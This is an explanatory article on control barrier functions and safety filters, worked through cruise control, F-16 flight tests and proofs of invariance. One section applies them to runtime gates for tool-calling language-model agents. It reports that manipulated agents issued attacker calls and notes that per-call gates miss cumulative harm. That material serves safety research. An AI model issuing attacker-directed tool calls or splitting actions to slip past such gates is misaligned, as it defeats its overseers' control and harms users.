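# Control barrier functions: what their safety guarantee covers, and why it weakens for software agents that act by tool calls

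## What is a control barrier function, and what problem does it solve?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control engineering, the design of rules by which cars, aircraft and robots steer themselves. It assigns a number to every state a machine can be in. The number is zero or more inside a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. A controller that limits how fast this number may fall can keep the machine inside the set for as long as it runs, and engineers can prove that it will under stated assumptions. The method took its present form around 2014, and engineers have since applied it to cruise control, walking robots, drones and a fighter jet. More recently, researchers have asked whether something like it could restrain software agents built on language models.

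### A car that must keep its distance

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver chose and slows it down behind slower traffic. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses it as a main example. The car's speed v, the speed w of the car in front, and the distance D between the two cars make up the *state* x, which is the list of facts about a system that, with the next command, determines what happens next. The command, which engineers call the *control input*, is the force u at the wheels, positive to accelerate and negative to brake. The engine, brakes and road surface limit this force.

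The *dynamics* are the rule that says how the state changes under a given input. With a prime for "rate of change over time", the car's dynamics are:

v' = (u − F) / M
w' = a
D' = w − v

M is the car's mass, F is the drag on it, and a is the acceleration of the car in front, over which the car behind has no say. The input appears only in the first line. The controller cannot set the distance directly; it can only change its own speed and wait for the distance to follow. In general notation, engineers write such a system as

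x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) describes how the state drifts when the input is zero and g(x) describes how the input pushes on it.

Next comes the requirement. A common rule for drivers asks for a gap, in metres, of at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. With speed in metres per second, that makes 1.8v metres, so Ames and colleagues define

h(x) = D − 1.8v

The *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. In one of their simulations, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 metres behind a leader moving at 10 m/s. At that point h is 117.6, so the state is far inside the set. The aim is to keep h from ever dropping below zero. This property is called *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

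### Why a safe present is not enough

Checking the rule constantly and braking once the car breaks it would not always prevent a crash, because a car cannot stop instantly. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 54 metres from a stationary queue. It obeys the rule exactly, since half of 108 is 54. But hard braking on a dry road slows a car by perhaps 8 m/s every second, and at that rate it needs 56 metres to stop, so it will hit the queue.

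Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat this as the basic problem of safety-critical control: an action that violates nothing now can lead to a state from which every later action ends in failure. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, works out the simplest case, a body that moves towards a wall at speed v and can slow down at a rate of at most u_max. The body has not hit the wall as long as its distance p is positive. To be able to avoid the wall it needs more, namely

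p ≥ v² / (2 u_max)

The needed distance grows with the square of the speed, so the condition depends on speed as well as position.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a safe set from the constraint set, which contains all states that break no rule at this moment. A safe set must lie within the constraint set, and from each of its states some permissible series of inputs must keep the system inside the safe set. For a model car on a small race track, the largest possible safe set nearly fills the track at low speed. As speed rises, it shrinks inward from the edges, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. Ames and colleagues found the same effect in cruise control. With unlimited wheel force, their simulated car kept its headway but accelerated and braked beyond comfortable limits. Once they capped the force, they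 had to replace D − 1.8v with a more complicated function whose safe set contains only states from which the allowed braking is enough.

### What a safety filter does

Most of the controllers that engineers would like to use, such as a human pilot or a neural network that learned to fly from examples, come with no proof of safety. A *safety filter* sits between such a controller and the machine. It passes a proposed command if the command is safe and otherwise replaces it. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the filter needs a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy that can always keep the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. Some filters do nothing until the system reaches the boundary of the safe set and then switch to the fallback, which can make the motion jerky if the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Filters built on barrier functions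 usually solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permissible command closest to the proposed one.

A safety filter is attractive because nobody has to understand the controller. If the filter can correct any command it receives, the proof only has to cover the machine and the filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a modified F-16 jet at Edwards Air Force Base, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, whose share increases from zero to one as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region. The limits covered g-forces, minimum and maximum altitude, and a virtual fence in the air. The pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break these limits, but the aircraft stayed within them in every test. Away from the limits, the filter did not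 change the pilot's commands. Fourteen scenarios cannot establish a guarantee for all flights, which has to come from the mathematics.

### The barrier condition

The condition requires that, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input keeps h from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. The system may therefore approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close, and at the boundary h must not fall at all.

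In symbols, h is a control barrier function if for every state x in the safe set there is an allowed input u with

h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and receives input u. For the car, the dynamics give h' = w − v − 1.8(u − F)/M. Braking makes u negative, which increases h'.

The function α on the right is a *class K* function, which means it is continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. It limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. If h' never drops below −γh, then h after time t is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. A controller that always respects the limit therefore makes the safe set forward invariant, provided that h and the controller are smooth enough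 and that an input within the physical limits exists at every state.

In the cruise control example, γ determines how early and how hard the car brakes. Suppose the car starts at 18 m/s behind a leader that stays at 10 m/s, so h at first falls by 8 every second. The car's controller keeps commanding a constant speed, and a filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. With γ = 0.1 per second, the filter starts slowing the car when h has dropped to 80, at a gap of about 112 metres, and never brakes harder than about 0.55 m/s². With γ = 1, it starts at a gap of about 40 metres and has to brake at up to 2.1 m/s². In both cases the car ends up at 10 m/s, 18 metres behind the leader, with h close to zero and never below it. Kim describes the same trade-off in general terms. A steep α permits a fast approach but requires strong action late, possibly stronger than the machine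 can deliver, whereas a shallow α requires little force but slows the machine down far from any danger.

α lets h fall while the car is well inside the safe set, so the car can drive normally there. Requiring that h never fall would also keep the car safe, but it would prevent the car from closing up on the leader from 150 metres, since any such approach lowers h.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind control barrier functions is much older than the name. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo studied when solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives an English version of the German original. Roughly, one of its theorems is that a solution can continue within a closed set exactly when, from each point of the set, there are arbitrarily short steps that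 end in the set and match the direction of motion as closely as one likes. In modern terms, if the safe set is given by a smooth function h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, a system without inputs stays inside if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every boundary point. The condition does not restrict h' in the interior. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), other mathematicians, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, independently rediscovered the result.

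Engineers took it up when they needed to verify *hybrid* systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when software controls a physical plant. The direct approach is to compute every state the system could reach and check that none is unsafe, but this is very hard for complicated systems. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) avoids this computation by using a function B, called a barrier certificate. B must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all starting states, and never increasing where it equals zero. If such a function exists, no trajectory can get from a starting state to an unsafe one, so engineers can verify safety without calculating any trajectories. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for B.

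A barrier certificate is a way to check a system that is already complete, so it doesn't specify what a controller should do. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, added the control input by requiring only that at each state some input exists that keeps the system safe. But their condition amounts to h' ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is too strict. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, introduced a relaxed version and used it in a cruise controller. Their barrier function grows to infinity at the boundary. The 2016 paper compares it with the form h' ≥ −α(h), which uses finite values and still makes sense if a disturbance pushes the system slightly outside the set. If the safe set is closed and bounded with a smooth boundary, and some suitably smooth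 controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies this relaxed condition.

Barrier functions are closely related to Lyapunov functions, which control engineers have long used to prove stability. A Lyapunov function keeps decreasing as the system moves, which proves that the system settles at a chosen point. A barrier function proves only that the system never leaves a set, within which it can move freely.

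### From machines to software agents

Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the notion of safety as "nothing bad ever happens" to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of programs. The notion is now being applied to software again, in *language-model agents*. These are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal in plain language, requests an action, reads the result and requests the next one until it is done. Each request is a *tool call*, a structured instruction to run a function, for example to delete a file or send a payment. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, treat the model as the controller and the software around it as the machine under control. They give two reasons to want a guarantee from outside the model. Some calls, such as wiring a payment,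 are irreversible. The model is also opaque and is replaced within months, so an argument about one particular model soon stops applying.

A safety filter is attractive for software agents for the same reason as in the F-16. The software version is a *gate*, which checks a tool call before it runs and allows, blocks or replaces it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a simple gate that allows or rejects a call based on the tool's name, its arguments and the current contents of the database, without using a language model. In one set of tests with *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, manipulated agents still issued the attacker's call in about two fifths of cases, and the gate blocked every one. But a barrier function for a car also does something harder than blocking forbidden actions, which is to ensure that permitted actions never add up to a state with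 no safe way out. A gate that checks each payment separately will allow ten small payments that together empty the account.

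## How does the quadratic program keep a system in its safe set?

The barrier condition usually permits many inputs. A car far behind its leader may accelerate, coast or brake without violating it. The *control barrier function quadratic program* (CBF-QP) selects the permitted input closest to the one the driver or controller proposed. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic expression, here the squared distance from the proposed input, subject to linear constraints.

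### The program

At each moment the filter reads the state x and the desired input u_des, and solves

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖²
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The program solves for u, the input that the machine will receive. The first line measures how far u departs from the desired input. With several inputs, such as steering and braking, it adds up the squared change in each. The factor ½ simplifies the algebra and doesn't change the solution.

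The second line is the barrier condition h' ≥ −α(h) with h' written out. By the chain rule, h' equals the gradient of h (the list of its slopes in each state variable) multiplied by x' = f(x) + g(x)u. The product with f is L_f h, the rate at which h would change if the input were zero. The product with g is L_g h, the amount that each unit of input adds to that rate. The L stands for *Lie derivative*, the mathematical name for a rate of change along a flow. For the car with h = D − 1.8v,

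L_f h = w − v + 1.8F/M
L_g h = −1.8/M

so every extra newton at the wheels lowers h' by 1.8/M.

The constraint is linear in u even when h, f and g are nonlinear functions of x. The current state x is known when the filter solves the program, so L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are fixed numbers, and u appears only to the first power because the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u. With one input, the constraint is an upper or lower bound on u. With two, the permitted inputs fill one side of a straight line, and exactly one of them is nearest to u_des. If u entered the dynamics through a square or a sine, the permitted inputs could form several separate regions, and a solver might return an input that is nearest to u_des only within its own region.

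Quadratic programs of this size take little computing time. Ames and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that controllers of this type ran on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

### The closed form for one constraint

With a single constraint and no input limits, a short formula replaces the solver. Put the desired input into the left side of the constraint and call the result m:

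m = L_f h + L_g h u_des + α(h)

*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) calls this number the nominal CBF margin. If m is zero or positive, the desired input already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it through unchanged. If m is negative, the nearest permitted input lies on the edge of the permitted region, where the left side of the condition equals zero.

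The shortest way to a straight edge is perpendicular to it, which here means along L_g h. Any sideways movement would change the input without raising h'. So the answer has the form u_des + λL_g h for some number λ. Putting this into the constraint gives m + λ‖L_g h‖² = 0, and therefore

u = u_des, if m ≥ 0
u = u_des − m L_g h / ‖L_g h‖², if m < 0

In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) derived the formula for the case u_des = 0 from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for the optimum of a constrained problem. The formula divides by ‖L_g h‖², so it fails wherever the input has no immediate effect on h. Whether a permitted input exists there depends on the choice of h (see the next section).

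Suppose the car weighs 1,650 kg, as in the 2016 paper, and drives at 18 m/s, 38 metres behind a leader moving steadily at 10 m/s. Its controller proposes a force of 171 newtons, which would offset drag and hold the speed. Then h = 38 − 32.4 = 5.6 and h' = −8, so choosing α(h) = h gives m = −8 + 5.6 = −2.4. The filter subtracts 2.4 × 1,650 / 1.8 = 2,200 newtons from the proposed force, which leaves a braking force of 2,029 newtons at the wheels. With drag included, the car slows by 1.33 m/s every second.

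The correction is zero when m = 0 and grows as m falls, so the input doesn't jump when the filter starts to intervene. Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting controller is *locally Lipschitz*, which means that near any state, the input changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Their proof requires L_g h to be non-zero throughout the region in question and the functions in the formula to be locally Lipschitz too. Because the controller is locally Lipschitz, the controlled system has exactly one solution from each starting state, and the safety proof relies on that.

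### A point that must stay on one side of zero

The smallest example has a single state variable. A point moves along a line with x' = u, and it must stay at x ≥ 0, so h = x. Here L_f h = 0 and L_g h = 1. With α(h) = h, the constraint becomes

u + x ≥ 0, or u ≥ −x

At x = 0.5 the controller proposes u = −2, which would carry the point past zero in a quarter of a second. The filter permits nothing below −0.5, so its output is −0.5. As the point moves left, the bound tightens. If the controller keeps proposing −2, the filter's output is always −x, and the motion follows x' = −x, whose solution is

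x(t) = 0.5e^(−t)

After one second the point is at 0.18, and after five seconds it is at 0.003. It gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

If the point started at x = 3, the filter would leave the same proposal of −2 unchanged until the point reached x = 2, and then begin to slow the point. It leaves any proposal to move right unchanged everywhere in the safe set.

### Several constraints at once

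A robot that must avoid two obstacles can have a barrier function for each, so the permitted inputs must lie on the correct side of two edges. Moving the input onto one edge may push it across the other. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes a filter that handles this problem. If the desired input violates one constraint, the filter applies the one-constraint formula and checks the result against the other constraint. If the result fails, the filter solves two linear equations for the input at which both constraints hold with equality.

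Even when the desired input violates both constraints, the nearest permitted input may lie on the edge of only one. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, simulated a point mass steering past two round obstacles. During part of the run, moving the input onto both edges gave a safe input further from the desired one than necessary. Goel's filter detects this from the sign of λ for each constraint and then tries the other combinations. It averaged 17 microseconds per call, against 660 for a standard solver, and their outputs agreed to within one ten-millionth. The slowest call matters more than the average because a control loop has to meet its deadline every time. Goel's filter took at most 3.8 milliseconds, against 20 for the solver.

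Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) give formulas for safety filters with any number of constraints in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. They divide the state space into regions according to which constraints hold with equality, with a separate formula for each region. The number of candidate regions grows very quickly with the number of constraints, but a moving system tends to stay in one region for a while, so their filter tries the last region first. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter had to search for a new region at only 8 of 3,000 time steps.

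Mestres and colleagues avoid using a solver for practical reasons. Engineers must certify a solver for every flight situation before an aircraft can use it in its control loop, and even a certified solver may not finish on time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error in many parallel simulations, solving an optimisation problem for every action takes too much computation. The blending filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the F-16 also uses no optimisation.

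### Why h never becomes negative

The safety proof requires only that the input satisfy h' ≥ −α(h), not that it be the closest permitted input to u_des, so the proof also covers Goel's safe but needlessly large correction. Minimising the distance to u_des keeps the input as close to what the driver or controller proposed as the inequality allows.

For α(h) = γh the proof takes a few lines. Multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate the product:

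(e^(γt) h)' = e^(γt) (h' + γh)

The barrier condition makes the bracket zero or positive, so the product never decreases. At time zero it equals h(0), which gives e^(γt) h(t) ≥ h(0), or

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there. The point on the line follows this lower limit exactly, because the controller keeps pushing it toward the boundary and the filter lets it approach as fast as the condition allows.

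For other choices of α, engineers use the *comparison lemma*. It compares h with a quantity y that starts at the same value and falls at the fastest permitted rate, y' = −α(y). Since h never falls faster than the condition allows, it can't drop below y. And y can't cross zero, because α(0) = 0 makes its rate of change zero there. The lemma reduces a question about a system with perhaps dozens of state variables to one about a single variable. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) works out which one-variable equations can serve for the comparison, and therefore the minimum a barrier function must satisfy.

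*Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) proves by contradiction that h stays nonnegative, without using a comparison system. Suppose h were negative at some time t₁, and let t₀ be the last moment before t₁ when h was zero. Then h is negative between t₀ and t₁. If α is also defined for negative numbers and is negative there, −α(h) is positive, so h must be rising. But h can't be negative if it has been rising from zero, so no such t₁ exists.

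This argument uses the barrier condition slightly outside the safe set as well as inside it. If the condition holds only inside, the proof can use Nagumo's theorem instead, which requires h' ≥ 0 on the boundary. The gradient of h must then be nonzero on the boundary. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues points out that the 2016 paper did not state this requirement explicitly.

Without it, the barrier condition can hold even when the system leaves its safe set. Let a point move left at constant speed, x' = −1, and choose h = x³. The safe set is again x ≥ 0, and the point leaves it. Yet h' = −3x², which equals −α(h) for α(h) = 3h^(2/3), so the barrier condition holds at every state in the set. This happens because the slope of h is zero at x = 0, which makes h' zero there even though the point is still moving. With h = x, h' = −1 at the boundary, so the condition correctly fails.

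The proof covers only the time for which the system's equations have a solution. The barrier condition alone does not prevent the state from going to infinity in finite time. If the safe set is closed and bounded, this can't happen, because the state stays inside the set.

### Cruise control with a speed goal

So far some other controller has supplied u_des. The cruise controller in the 2016 paper has no separate controller of that kind and puts the goal into the program itself. For this it uses a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF), a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that some input can always make shrink at a required rate. The driver's chosen speed is 22 m/s, so

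V = (v − 22)²

If V' ≤ −cV for a positive constant c, then V shrinks exponentially and the speed converges to 22 m/s. With the paper's values, and leaving out a term that does not affect the answer, the program is

minimise ((u − F)/M)² + 100δ²
subject to
V' ≤ −10V + δ (approach 22 m/s)
the barrier condition (keep the distance)
−0.25Mg ≤ u ≤ 0.25Mg (stay within the force limits)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and (u − F)/M is the car's own acceleration. The program solves for both u and δ, where δ is a *slack variable*, the amount by which the car may miss the required progress towards its target speed. The weight of 100 heavily penalizes missing it.

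The car starts at 18 m/s, so V = 16. Without slack, the speed condition would require V' ≤ −160, which takes an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. The force limits allow only about 2.45 m/s², so the slack δ has to make up the difference. The conflict is worse once the car is following a leader closely at 10 m/s. The speed condition without slack would then require 60 m/s², while the barrier condition allows almost no acceleration. If both conditions were strict, the program would have no solution.

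In the simulation, the car sped up to its chosen speed of 22 m/s while the road ahead was clear, then braked and settled at the leader's speed, keeping the required distance throughout. It sped up more slowly and began to brake earlier than the version without force limits.

The earlier braking comes from the barrier function that replaces D − 1.8v when the force is limited. Ames and colleagues assume that the leader may brake as hard as it can, and calculate the gap from which the following car can still keep 1.8 seconds' distance with its own limited braking. They give an exact version of this calculation, which ignores drag, and a simpler, more cautious version. If the car is travelling at 18 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 0.25g, the original rule requires a gap of 32.4 metres. By the paper's formulas, the exact version requires 49.6 metres and the cautious one 78.1.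 The car also followed at a greater distance with the cautious version in the simulation.

The theory does not fully cover this simulation. Ames and colleagues prove that the program's output is locally Lipschitz when the force has no limits. The safety proof needs this property, but they say it is not assured when the limits are included. Mestres and colleagues later proved it for programs with input limits, under two conditions. A solution must exist at every state, and the constraints that hold with equality must be linearly independent, so that none merely repeats the others.

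### Why the goal may give way and the rule may not

Only the speed condition contains the slack variable δ, because driving below the chosen speed loses some time but breaking the distance rule may cause a crash. The invariance proof also requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment. If the barrier condition had slack too, the program could trade distance for speed whenever the penalty on the speed error became large enough, and h could become negative.

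The weight on δ affects how closely the car pursues its goal, but not whether the barrier condition holds. Xu and colleagues show this for a program that minimises ‖u‖² + k²δ². Suppose some input û satisfies both the goal condition and the barrier condition with δ = 0. The minimum is then at most ‖û‖², so δ² ≤ ‖û‖²/k². A large enough k therefore makes δ as small as one likes wherever the two conditions are compatible. Where they conflict, δ grows and the barrier condition still holds. An earlier method, which Ames and colleagues contrast with theirs, combined safety and stability in a single control law and could fail to yield a controller when the two conflicted.

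However, the program does not guarantee progress. The car may follow a slow leader indefinitely, as a driver would expect, but a robot can also stop in front of an obstacle that it could have gone around.

An ordinary controller can express the goal instead of a Lyapunov function. For lane keeping, the 2016 paper uses a linear steering controller and lets the program depart from the controller's output when necessary. On a simulated curved road, the car stayed within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre, with a sideways acceleration below 0.3g.

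### Reciprocal and zeroing barrier functions

The main cruise control simulations used the older, *reciprocal* form of barrier function B, whose growth to infinity at the boundary is where the word "barrier" comes from. The simplest example is B = 1/h; the cruise controller used B = −log(h/(1 + h)). The condition limits how fast B may grow:

B' ≤ γ/B

A *zeroing* barrier function is the h of the preceding pages, which falls to zero at the boundary.

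Inside the safe set, the two forms limit motion in much the same way. For B = 1/h, the condition B' ≤ γ/B becomes h' ≥ −γh³, which is the usual barrier condition with α(h) = γh³. With γ = 1, the point at x = 0.5 can move left at a speed of at most 0.125, instead of 0.5. After five seconds of constant pushing, it would be at 0.27 rather than 0.003. A zeroing function with α(h) = h³ would give the same motion.

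A reciprocal barrier function has no finite value at h = 0 and no meaning outside the safe set, so a filter that uses it cannot compute an input if a gust or a sensor error carries the system across the boundary. A zeroing function becomes negative there, and its constraint still applies. At x = −0.2, the constraint u ≥ −x requires the point to move right at a speed of at least 0.2, which brings it back towards the safe set. Xu and colleagues describe the zeroing function as having "two sides of zero" and the reciprocal function as having only "one side of infinity". If a disturbance makes the reciprocal condition impossible to satisfy, the input has to grow without bound, whereas with a zeroing function the system can cross the boundary under a finite input.

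Very large numbers are also hard for the small computers inside machines to handle. When Ames and colleagues ran the cruise controller with each form, both met all constraints, but the zeroing form produced smoother acceleration. They suspect, from what they call limited experience, that the reciprocal form reacts too sharply near the boundary, where a small change in the state causes a huge change in B. According to the 2019 overview, engineers now usually prefer the zeroing form.

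## What must be true for the guarantee to hold?

The proof that h never becomes negative rests on assumptions that engineers have to check for each machine. In the form that Ames and colleagues give in their 2019 overview, the *invariance theorem* has these hypotheses:

- The system starts in the safe set, so h ≥ 0 at time zero.
- The gradient of h is nonzero wherever h = 0.
- At every state in the set, some input within the machine's real limits satisfies h' ≥ −α(h).
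- The controller always chooses such an input, and its output is locally Lipschitz in the state, so that the equations of motion have exactly one solution.

The conclusion is that the system stays in the set for as long as the solution exists.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

A system that starts outside the set has already broken the rule. A filter with a zeroing function then steers it back toward the set, but the system may never reach it. For example, the point at x = −0.2 from the previous section approaches zero but never gets there if it moves at the lowest permitted speed. A system can also leave its set if the gradient of h vanishes on the boundary, as in that section's example of h = x³.

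Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which no permitted input is strong enough to keep the system safe. A quantity x follows x' = x + u and must stay at or below 2, while u can range only from −1 to 1. At x = 2, even u = −1 leaves x' = 1, so x passes the limit. Once x is above 1, it grows under every permitted input and will eventually pass 2. From x = 1.5, it reaches 2 within 0.7 seconds, even with u = −1 throughout. The largest set in which a controller can keep x is therefore x ≤ 1.

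Without the Lipschitz requirement, a system can leave its safe set even when the barrier condition holds throughout that set. Suppose a point moves with x' = u and must stay at x ≥ 0, with α(h) = 2√h. A controller that always approaches zero at the highest permitted speed uses u = −2√x, which takes the point from x = 1 to zero in one second. If the controller uses −2√|x| for negative x, the point can then stay at zero or leave the set along x = −(t − 1)², since both solve the equation. The barrier condition doesn't determine which happens. The solution isn't unique because the square root has infinite slope at zero. With α(h) = h, the point never reaches zero, even at the highest permitted speed.

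Xu and colleagues excluded such behaviour for a filter with one constraint by requiring α to be locally Lipschitz. With several constraints, a filter's output can jump even if everything in the program varies smoothly. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give an example with two inputs, a desired input of (−2, 0), and the constraints

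u₁ ≤ 1
u₁ + xu₂ ≥ 1 + x

At x = 0 the constraints force u₁ = 1 and leave u₂ free, so the solution is (1, 0). For every x between 0 and 1/3, the solution is (1, 1). The second input therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero, and a system that stays near x = 0 may switch rapidly between these two values.

At x = 0, no input satisfies both constraints with room to spare, so *Slater's condition*, which requires such an input, fails there. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) shows that for smooth problems of this kind, Slater's condition makes the controller's output continuous, so the equations of motion have a solution, although they may have several. If the machine has a single input, the output is also locally Lipschitz and the solution is unique. For more inputs, the paper revisits a counterexample by Stephen Robinson in which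 Slater's condition holds everywhere but the output changes arbitrarily fast relative to the state near one point. Without Slater's condition, the output can be discontinuous or even unbounded, and there may be no solution.

Agrawal and colleagues' fix starts from a controller known to satisfy every constraint. It draws a ball around that controller's input that just touches the nearest constraint, then chooses the input in the ball closest to the desired one. The resulting controller is Lipschitz and has a closed-form expression. But the method works only if such a controller is already known, or if the constraints always leave enough room to compute one.

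### Guarantees that assume their own conclusion

Kim argues that many safety claims in robotics skip the assumption about inputs. To show the error, Kim writes a deliberately empty theorem. It assumes that some controller keeps the system in the set, and concludes that the system stays in the set under that controller. The theorem is true but doesn't help anyone build the controller.

It is the same mistake to write down a function h, call it a control barrier function (CBF), and cite the invariance theorem. The definition of a CBF requires that a permitted input exist at every state. By the converse result from the first section, if a safe controller exists for a closed and bounded set, then under mild conditions h is a CBF. Assuming that h is a CBF is therefore nearly the same as assuming that a safe controller exists.

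Kim therefore separates *candidate* from *valid* CBFs. A candidate is any continuously differentiable h whose set contains only states that break no rule at that moment. It becomes valid once someone has shown that, at every state in the set, some input within the real limits satisfies the barrier condition. For obstacle avoidance, a common candidate is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of a minimum distance. Proving that this candidate is valid may take much more work than writing it down.

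Making the barrier condition a hard constraint in the program doesn't replace this proof, because the filter solves a new program at every moment, and an input permitted now may lead to a state where no input is permitted. *Recursive feasibility* is the property that every later program will have a solution too. If a program has no solution, the filter has no defined output and the theorem no longer applies.

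Kim presents the faulty argument as a composite and doesn't name or count the papers that make it, so the review doesn't show how common the error is.

A candidate can fail the condition even when its set is safe. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues gives a system with x₁' = −x₂/2 and x₂' = 1 − x₁³, and the function h = x₂ − x₁². On the boundary, h' = 1, so the system never leaves the set. Inside the set, h' = x₁h + 1. Because the set is unbounded, x₁ can be arbitrarily negative for any fixed positive h, so h' has no lower bound there and no function α can satisfy the condition. Engineers therefore know only that this proof doesn't work for a candidate that fails.

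### A body that cannot stop at once

A candidate can also fail because its set is too large. This happens with the *double integrator*, a body on a line whose acceleration is the control input:

p' = v
v' = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The body must stay at p ≥ 0, where p = 0 is a wall. By the stopping formula from the first section, it needs 2 units to stop when moving towards the wall at speed 2. If it starts only 1 unit away and immediately brakes fully, it still hits the wall after 0.59 seconds, at a speed of 1.41. No controller can make the set p ≥ 0 invariant, because this starting state is in the set and even full braking can't keep the body there. In Kim's extreme version, the body starts at the wall, moving into it at the speed of light. It satisfies p ≥ 0 at that instant, so an author who just assumes that a safe controller exists has declared the system safe.

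A smaller set works. It contains all states with p ≥ v²/2 when the body moves towards the wall, and all states with p ≥ 0 when it is at rest or moving away. For motion towards the wall,

h = p − v²/2
h' = v − vu = −|v|(1 − u)

Full braking, u = 1, makes h' zero, so it satisfies the barrier condition at every such state for any α. Every weaker input lowers h. When the body moves away or is at rest, h = p and h' = v, which is not negative. The function h is therefore a valid CBF.

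A filter that makes the smallest correction still violates the Lipschitz hypothesis at one corner of this set, even though h is valid. At that corner, the body rests against the wall and h' is zero for every input, so the filter would let through a command to push into the wall. At neighbouring boundary states where the body is moving slowly towards the wall, the filter must brake fully, so its output jumps between these states.

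### When the input does not act on h directly

If we used h = p for the wall, its rate of change would be v, which doesn't contain u. The barrier condition would be v ≥ −α(p), and the input could not affect whether this holds at the current moment. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the *relative degree* of h as the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. For h = p the relative degree is two, since p'' = u. The cruise control function D − 1.8v has relative degree one because it contains the car's own speed. Rules about position alone usually have relative degree two in machines whose inputs are forces.

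Xiao and Belta handle such rules with *high-order control barrier functions*. They build a chain in which each function is the rate of change of the one before plus a class K function of it. With the same constant k at both steps, the chain for the wall is

ψ₀ = p
ψ₁ = ψ₀' + kψ₀ = v + kp
ψ₂ = ψ₁' + kψ₁ = u + 2kv + k²p

The filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0, which is a linear constraint on u. This is the ordinary barrier condition for ψ₁, so ψ₁ never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. ψ₁ ≥ 0 is in turn the ordinary barrier condition for p, so p never becomes negative either. The bound on u varies smoothly with the state, which removes the jump at the wall.

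The guarantee covers only states where both p ≥ 0 and v + kp ≥ 0, so the body's speed towards the wall can be at most k times its distance from the wall. A larger k admits more starting states. Xiao and Belta point out that no choice of k or α helps if the body starts at the wall and is moving into it.

This construction doesn't account for input limits. At speed s the body may come as close as s/k, and at that distance ψ₂ ≥ 0 requires it to brake at ks. With braking limited to 1, the function is valid only for speeds up to 1/k. Allowing speeds up to 2 therefore requires k = 0.5 and an enforced speed limit of 2. At top speed the body must then keep 4 units of room, twice its stopping distance under full braking. Kim lists such restrictions on the range of states as one way to turn a candidate into a valid function.

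Xiao and Belta tested their method on a simulated car that must stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead. It starts 100 metres back at 20 m/s, while the leader drives at 13.89 m/s. In one comparison, the gap after 20 seconds was within half a millimetre of the minimum with linear class K functions, but about 13 metres above it with quadratic ones. They left the braking limit of 0.4g out of the program and reduced a factor multiplying the class K functions until the simulated braking stayed within the limit. The simulation shows that the condition can be met along that drive, but the theorem requires it to be met at every state in the set.

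The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues describes the version with linear functions, called *exponential* CBFs. In a simulation, exponential CBFs kept a walking robot's feet on stepping stones, which is a constraint on position and has relative degree two.

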